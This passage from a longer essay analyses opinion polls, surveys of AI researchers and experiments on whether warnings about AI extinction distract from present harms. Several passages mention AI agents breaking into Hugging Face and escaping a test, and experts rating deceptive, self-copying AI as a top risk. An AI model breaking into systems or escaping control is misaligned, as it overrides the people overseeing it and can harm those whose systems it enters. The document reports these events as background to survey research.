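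Questions about likelihood get lower answers, which vary a lot between polls. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026). About eight months later, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and only 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Fear of AI probably didn't halve in those months, when anger at the technology was growing. Some people may think AI could "destroy humanity" by ruining society while leaving people alive. The polls also sampled different groups.

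Several polls came out within ten days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. In one, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity (Common Dreams, 2026). In a Politico poll, most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026). In a third, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it (CBS News, 2026). These polls measured opinion at the height of the news about extinction. Showing how much that news changed people's minds would require answers to the same questions from before it.

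Nearer harms also score high when a question names them. In March, 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier poll with the same title as the September one. In October, the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked adults to rate the importance of various government goals for AI. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most people rated both goals as important when they didn't have to choose between them.

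### How the answer options change the result

The AP-NORC poll also found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported almost the same share, 63 percent, for February. Opinion seems to have barely changed through the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September.

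But 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three answers. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75 percent said "too quickly"; the comparable AP-NORC figure is 65 percent. Concern about the pace either stayed level or fell by ten percentage points, depending on how one treats the unsure, and the two polls can't show which.

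Whether a survey offers a middle answer also affects how much support for AI it finds. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American views on AI. In Pew's, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34 percent chose "more good". The questions differ in other ways too, but a reader who saw only one of these two surveys could think that AI had very few supporters or quite a lot, depending on which one they saw.

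All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the direction of opinion is much more certain than its strength. Answers to Pew's question have also become more negative, from about twice as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited in 2021 to more than five times as many by June 2026.

Roser included only surveys that choose their participants at random, leaving out panels that anyone can join. He cites one such panel's poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its random sample, 3 percent did. Careless or joking answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most, because a few extra percentage points can multiply a very small number. People also sign up for YouGov's panel, so its figures on AI deserve somewhat less confidence than Quinnipiac's, which come from calls to random telephone numbers.

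### When people have to choose

In its September poll, Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and the rest gave no opinion.

These answers are consistent with the 73 percent. Since 73 and 52 percent add up to 125 percent, at least a quarter of Americans must have said both that they were concerned about human survival and that they worried more about human misuse than about autonomous agents.

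The result shows that people fear other people more than they fear machines, but it doesn't separate present harms from future ones. A terrorist who designs a virus with AI would be a human using AI to harm humanity, and so is a fraudster who clones a voice today. We can therefore infer little about whether people want governments to prioritize deepfakes over the risk of extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi asked about that more directly, and the participants in their experiments were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones.

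### When people name the danger themselves

Some surveys avoid suggesting AI as an answer. In the summer of 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The table compares their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British people could pick up to three causes from a list.

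| Cause of extinction | Written in by respondents, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked about two each. Percentages should therefore be higher in the first column, and in most rows they are. Nuclear war is an exception, probably because many people wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. AI is the other exception, with about half as many mentions when people had to think of it themselves.

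Rethink Priorities offers two explanations, which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out because they are afraid of looking silly. If the second explanation is right, open questions understate people's fear of extinction from AI.

Smaller surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory used the same open format and got similar results. About 7 percent of American and 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI. All these surveys predate the news of 2026, and more people might well name AI now.

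The format also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause it by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. A writer could describe the same public as nearly unconcerned or very alarmed, depending on which figure they chose.

### Why so few voters rank AI first

The Argument's poll of May and June 2026 also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent named AI. This figure measures salience in the sense that McCombs and Shaw used in their Chapel Hill study, and it is very low for a technology that 27 percent of the same voters expected to end humanity.

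Jain adds that exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as a top issue. That makes it possible to work out how the two answers are related:

| | Put AI in their top two issues | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their top two issues, compared with about 5 percent of other voters. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be larger, or there could be none. Expecting extinction made little or no difference to whether a voter considered AI a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two did not think extinction was likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs, power bills or other nearer harms.

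Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. They compare it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Their poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

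Another explanation is that people would put extinction first only if they thought the risk was high. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of extinction from any cause, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent. Participants wanted much more spent on preventing it, but said the chance would have to be around 30 percent before it became the highest priority. This can explain many of Quinnipiac's 73 percent, who may be worried about a risk they consider small. It doesn't explain The Argument's 27 percent, who called extinction likely and so should already put the chance above 30 percent.

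For those people, helplessness may matter more. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, brought up the film *Terminator*, but he worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Of AI's future he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The poll also found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI. Voters may leave AI off a list of two issues because it doesn't help them choose between candidates.

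*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey in which AI ranked above a loved one's serious illness or death among Americans' fears. This doesn't necessarily make AI a top national issue, since people can intensely fear something, such as a parent's death, without considering it a political matter.

The low ranking also matters to the distraction hypothesis, because news about extinction can't push deepfakes or biased software off voters' list of priorities unless those harms are already on it. In early June 2026, AI was barely on the list, because voters put other issues ahead of both its present and future harms. The Argument's poll came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, however, so AI may since have become a bigger issue for voters.

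### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

In 2023, similar shares of American liberals (42 percent) and conservatives (45 percent) were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

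Other polls show a similar partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The parties were closer on Pew's broader question, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI.

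The news that each side reads doesn't obviously explain why liberals grew more worried while conservatives stayed where they were. Allaham and colleagues found that from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones in their articles on AI harms. Donald Trump's presidency may explain more. He has resisted calls to slow AI down, citing competition with China, and voters often take their view of an issue from politicians they like or dislike. This is a guess, because these polls didn't ask people why they had changed their minds.

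The trend among liberals is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction replaces concern about present harms. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans both to think AI was moving too fast and to want the government to limit its environmental damage. The two kinds of concern seem to go together. This is consistent with spillover from one concern to the other, but it could also mean that people who dislike AI tend to dislike everything about it.

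### The worry that AI researchers put first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,260 responses to a survey of AI researchers, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. A University College London team collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers for the preprint server arXiv and emailed the questionnaire to 99,516 of them. The respondents came from 92 countries, and about three-quarters worked at universities or research organizations.

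One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
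| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize the 3.4 percent figure and present it as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on speculative, long-term risks. They conclude that researchers see AI as "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it.

With 51 categories, though, nearly every worry gets a small share. Even bias, the central subject of AI ethics, has only 4.5 percent, which doesn't mean that researchers don't care about it. The shares also depend on how the coders defined the categories. "Alignment and control" means keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, which is much of what AI safety researchers work on. Adding this category to existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment gives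 12 percent, more than any single category in the table.

That 12 percent is an upper limit, because some answers fall into two of the categories and some have little to do with catastrophe. One answer coded as "advanced AI" only called artificial general intelligence the most interesting topic. But bias, privacy and inequality also add up to about 12 percent. The survey is strong evidence that researchers have no dominant worry, but weaker evidence that they put AI ethics ahead of AI safety.

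About 5 percent of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Ten percent of the second group named hype, compared with 2 percent of the first. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men.

The survey also included a list of harms taken from a 2023 poll of the British public. Researchers and the public picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while researchers ranked less social contact fourth. The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Over a third of the British public saw no way that AI could improve people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of researchers.

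### The probability that researchers give to extinction

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. Participants in its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had published at leading AI conferences and journals. According to Alexander, over half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

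Of the 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey, 1,321 answered the same question about extinction or disempowerment with no time limit. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Other participants got a version limited to the next 100 years, or one that specified a failure to control AI. The median for each of the three versions was 5 or 10 percent.

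The survey also asked about nearer harms. For each of eleven scenarios for the next 30 years, at least a third of participants thought substantial or extreme concern was deserved, according to AI Impacts. About 68 percent thought AI surpassing humans was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

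### How both results can be true

Suppose the two 2024 surveys describe the same 100 researchers. At least 50 would give extinction or disempowerment a 10 percent chance or more, and at most 12 would name anything related to it as their greatest worry. Even if all 12 belong to the first group, at least 38 researchers would see that much risk and still worry most about something else.

A researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, because extinction probably won't happen and misinformation is already here. The phrase "most worries you" also leaves unclear whether people should name the most likely harm, the worst one or the one that bothers them at work. Those 38 would have named extinction if they ranked their worries by expected deaths, so evidently many people don't rank worries that way.

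Voters in The Argument's poll showed the same pattern. In both cases, concern about a risk appears higher when people are asked about it alone than when they have to choose among many. Neither result is the "real" level of concern. For a government, the AI Impacts surveys are the better source on whether researchers consider catastrophe possible, and O'Donovan and colleagues on what researchers think about most.

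Neither survey asked participants to divide a research budget or a legislature's time among specific harms. Those answers would be more relevant to the dispute over which harms should come first.

### What each side says about the other's method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for a probability at all. They argue that this treats people who build AI as if they had privileged knowledge of its future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They add that the organization behind the AI Impacts surveys focuses on existential risk.

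Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that even unreliable guesses are informative. People used to say that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys disproved it. She also argues that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not they admit it. But she concedes that researchers' forecasts change with how questions are worded and differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate.

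Estimates can also depend on the format in which people give them. In a separate study that Grace discusses, researchers gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual format. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, this has happened only once, and that people who believed in a tiny risk would type 0 or 1 percent in her survey, not 5. Her reply is reasonable for the median, but the result is a good reason not to put much weight on the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

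She identifies a bigger weakness herself, which is that the question combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expects everyone to survive under a permanent AI-run dictatorship could therefore give a high probability, and some participants' comments mentioned such outcomes. Headlines that report the result as a "risk of extinction" overstate what researchers said.

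Critics also suspect that people who fear AI are more willing to answer such a survey. To limit this bias, AI Impacts doesn't mention risk in its invitation and pays participants, usually $50. In 2023 only about 10 percent of participants called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5 percent, so the figure can't come only from enthusiasts. Some people decline because they share the concern behind the distraction hypothesis. Of the twelve people who explained why they declined the 2024 survey, two objected to its likely consequences, including more attention for long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

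Grace in turn criticizes the University College London survey for a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for hers in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent for the same survey. All three figures are correct but measure different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6 percent), 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3 percent). Grace's 15 percent includes everyone who answered any question, so the fair comparison is with 7.6 percent, which is still only about half her rate.

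She also complains that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires and didn't clearly explain how it chose whom to invite. The 2026 paper, which appeared after her criticism, explains that the team used only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, and took the names of invitees from four subject categories on arXiv. The team didn't pay respondents, and it acknowledges that people who like such questions were probably more likely to respond.

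Most of the gap between 3 percent and 50 percent comes from the surveys asking different questions. Grace's survey has the better sampling method, but fixing every flaw in either survey would probably not close the gap.

### Risk specialists and other groups

Experts on AI risk give high ratings to both present and future harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They did so over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

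The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to copy itself, had the highest estimate, at 21.5 percent. False information and the concentration of power were also among the five most severe risks. Even with practical safeguards, the estimates stayed above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

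These percentages are not comparable with Grace's. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent. The experts also rated each risk separately, so they never had to prioritize one over another. Still, their answers show that specialists don't consistently treat present dangers as mild and future ones as severe.

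The choice of participants can matter more than any of this. When the organizers of a 2026 public event at Harvard University about existential risk asked their audience nearly the same question as Grace's 2023 survey, the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent in Grace's survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that people who spend an evening on AI and extinction are not typical. The organizers also added the condition that AI development continues "unimpeded", and they had respondents choose from ranges instead of writing in a number.

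Researchers and the public may agree more about what to do about AI than about which harms to fear. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A truck driver who expects to lose his job and a researcher who expects to lose control of a model could both support a slowdown.

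## Experiments on what headlines and messages do

To find out whether news about extinction makes people care less about deepfakes or biased software, researchers need to decide at random who reads what. A poll can't separate the effect of such news from worries its readers may already have had. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three randomized experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Headlines about extinction made participants more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. These experiments are the most direct test of this distraction hypothesis so far, though they measured only the opinions of individual readers.

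### Five headlines and three ratings

The first study took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could join more than one study.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not in style.

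In Study 1, participants rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm or benefit. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people were considering both likelihood and severity when they answered, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, participants gave all three ratings and rated every statement on the list, whereas those in the first two studies had rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

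The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, or about 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
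| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the increase in Study 1 is statistically significant (adjusted p < 0.05). That increase fits spillover rather than distraction.

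Participants in Study 3 also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally, which is strange, since human extinction would presumably matter more than biased hiring. They may have rated biased hiring near the top of the scale, leaving little room to rate extinction higher. The impact ratings are therefore an imprecise measure, and the only result that supports the distraction hypothesis comes from them.

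### The exception in Study 2

In Study 2, people who read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, the largest change on a ten-point scale in the table. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased loan decision may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the headlines also appeared to make immediate harms seem more likely, so the study doesn't clearly show that overall concern fell.

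How much to trust the 0.42 depends on how many other hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. They registered 69 before collecting their data, 27 of them for Study 2. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will look significant. If all 69 hypotheses were false and the tests were independent, we would expect three or four significant results, and the chance of at least one would be 97 percent.

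Researchers compensate by adjusting the p-values upward. The simplest method multiplies each one by the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.03 among 27 tests becomes 0.81. Hoes and Gilardi's adjustment is milder, turning 0.03 into 0.37. The adjusted p-value for the fall in rated impact was 0.051, just above the threshold.

Study 3, which had more participants who each rated more statements, found a small increase in concern from extinction headlines, whereas Study 2 found a decrease. This is a better reason to doubt the decrease than its narrowly missing the significance threshold, since a p-value of 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049. However, Study 3 had only American participants, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so Study 3 could not have detected a decrease that occurred only among British readers.

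### Why "no consistent effect" is weaker than "no effect"

Study 3 may have found no significant effect because there is none or because the effect is too small for it to detect. The published increase of 0.11, with a p-value of 0.45, implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside this range, but a fall of 0.1 or 0.2 is inside it. To show that extinction headlines do not meaningfully reduce concern about immediate risks, researchers would have to decide in advance what size of fall would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes falls of that size or larger.

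Hoes and Gilardi's title is stronger than their evidence. In the article, they report finding no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The control group also limits what the experiments can show, because people in it read nothing about AI. A newspaper with limited space might run a story about extinction instead of one about deepfakes. Even if the extinction story did not lower readers' concern about deepfakes, they would miss whatever concern the deepfake story would have raised. Testing for that kind of distraction requires comparing the group that read about extinction with the group that read about immediate harms.

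### Opinions, newsrooms and budgets

Participants could score every harm as high as they liked on the three ratings, whereas editors and legislators have to choose among harms. Studies 1 and 2 also included a ranking of impacts and a question about signing a petition for responsible AI development, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

The distraction argument also concerns executives and politicians, whom paid survey participants do not represent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against a "simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

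Institutions could become distracted while the public's opinions stay the same. For example, a foundation could move a grant from an algorithmic bias project to research on loss of control even if nobody outside it had changed their mind about bias. Conversely, readers might become slightly less worried about deepfakes without any law or budget changing, since lawmakers often respond to other pressures.

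The experiments also didn't test exposure over time. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while people encounter real news for months, and an effect too small to notice after one reading might build up or fade. The experiments took place in early 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and laboratory heads called for a slowdown. A headline about losing control of AI may seem more believable to someone who knows that agents have already escaped from a test.

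### Longer warnings and human-like language

A newer experiment used article excerpts instead of headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of passages from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. After reading it, participants rated AI's effect on society less positively than they had beforehand and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

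Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and can therefore support the absence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi lacked this kind of evidence. For views on whether AI will replace human workers, the data were about seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one. But this result is weak evidence about concern, because the questions were about whether AI would match doctors and teachers and whether people would prefer it to them. Someone can expect AI doctors to be better without worrying about job losses.

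The evidence on whether the packet changed readers' views about losing control of AI was inconclusive, although a text about doom would be expected to affect those views most. Too few people may have read the packet to reveal a moderate change. The result on safety testing is uncertain for a different reason. Participants answered different questions before and after reading, which could account for some of the apparent change.

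The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views. Another 718 people read neutral explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, either with phrases such as "how they think" or with those phrases removed. The wording made little difference to their views, including how they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself by responsibility for a harm. This is some evidence against the complaint that headlines about a model that "went rogue" lead readers to excuse the company. It isn't decisive, because an explanation of how a recommendation system works gives readers much less reason to blame a machine than a report of a break-in does.

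### The Seismic message test

People who want the public to act on AI want to know what kind of message works best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling one as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. These two picks determine five of the six possible comparisons between the four messages. For example, if someone picks A as the most compelling and D as the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C both rank above D, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

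The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is to calculate a score for each message:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

In this test each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as the best 1,300 times and as the worst 600 times would score 0.2. If everyone chose at random, each message would be best and worst about 875 times each, and would score zero. The method's main advantage over the scales in the Zurich experiments is that people can't give everything a high rating.

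Jobs ranked first, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk ranked last overall. It was last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public, but their test ranked messages against each other, and a message can rank last and still be effective. The test had no control group and did not record whether anyone signed a petition, so all the messages might have moved people to act, or none. It also relied on participants' judgments of what would persuade them, and such judgments are often wrong. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected job risks to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

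Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write about a theme. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score.

The order of the themes doesn't match the division between present and future harms either. Weapons of mass destruction are a possible future catastrophe, yet they ranked above inequality and mental health, which are often present harms. Fear of losing jobs is also largely about the future, since American unemployment was low when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote. People seem to have preferred themes involving dangers they could picture happening to themselves or their families.

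Trippenbach and Scala are campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, and they count themselves among the people whom warnings of extinction moved to act. They therefore had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last in the message test. But they had already concluded from a five-country survey that jobs and relationships were the most promising subjects, and they describe the test as validating that conclusion.

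Message tests by political groups, even when perfectly run, can show that a message wins votes without showing that its claims are true or that viewers became more concerned about AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarizes experiments with more than 1,000 videos and finds that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example script includes the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has "no credible empirical basis".

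### Do psychological barriers explain the low ranking?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why people don't respond to talk of extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

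The first explanation draws on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs. If so, a frightening article about extinction should fail or backfire. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, describes a master's project at Oxford that tested this fairly directly. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, with a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 percent of the control group. The fearful article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development, but all three articles increased support for regulation by similar amounts.

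Each tone was tested with only one article, so some other difference between the texts might explain the results, and Johanna admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject messages about their own extinction. The success of the children's theme in Seismic's test is also hard to reconcile with that idea, since participants in the focus groups kept bringing up the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, because people in experiments are paid to read to the end, whereas people at home can scroll past anything that upsets them.

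Exponential growth bias, though well documented, doesn't explain the ranking well. Anyone who underestimates how fast AI will improve should also underestimate how many jobs it will threaten, yet jobs ranked first. To test this explanation, researchers could teach some participants how repeated doubling works and see whether a message about extinction then persuades them more.

The third explanation has better support. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether distant risks feel closer when people imagine them in their own lives. Participants spent a few minutes writing a personal story with an AI system that knew some facts about them. In one experiment (1,007 people), the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other (894 people), it was about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting the participant's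 daily life. Comparison groups read a ready-made story on a related subject or wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Compared with the ready-made stories, personal ones increased the feeling of closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium). Their effect on policy views was less consistent, at 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive, but they also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments, which could explain some of the difference.

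Few people had any experience of a satellite attack, yet a short exercise was enough to make one feel personal. If the same is true of AI, campaigners could write messages about extinction that include the personal reference points their messages have lacked so far. However, nobody in these experiments wrote about AI risk, and a delayed appointment is much easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

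Seismic's participants may have understood the message but ranked it below other concerns, which is a simpler explanation than a psychological barrier. Some people responded this way to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, about 31 percent of respondents disagreed with the statement, and 36 percent of those who disagreed (about 11 percent of all respondents) said that other priorities were more important.

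### From present harms to future ones

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about present harms to reduce future ones. They argue that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Hoes and Gilardi looked for spillover in the opposite direction, from future harms to present ones.

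In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested a similar sequence on groups of liberals and conservatives in two rounds of dial tests (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened to scripts that began with current problems such as jobs, data centers' power use and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finally to regulation.

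In the first round, in July, the scripts cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants in this round supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Catastrophic risks then seemed much more plausible to them, and many were horrified.

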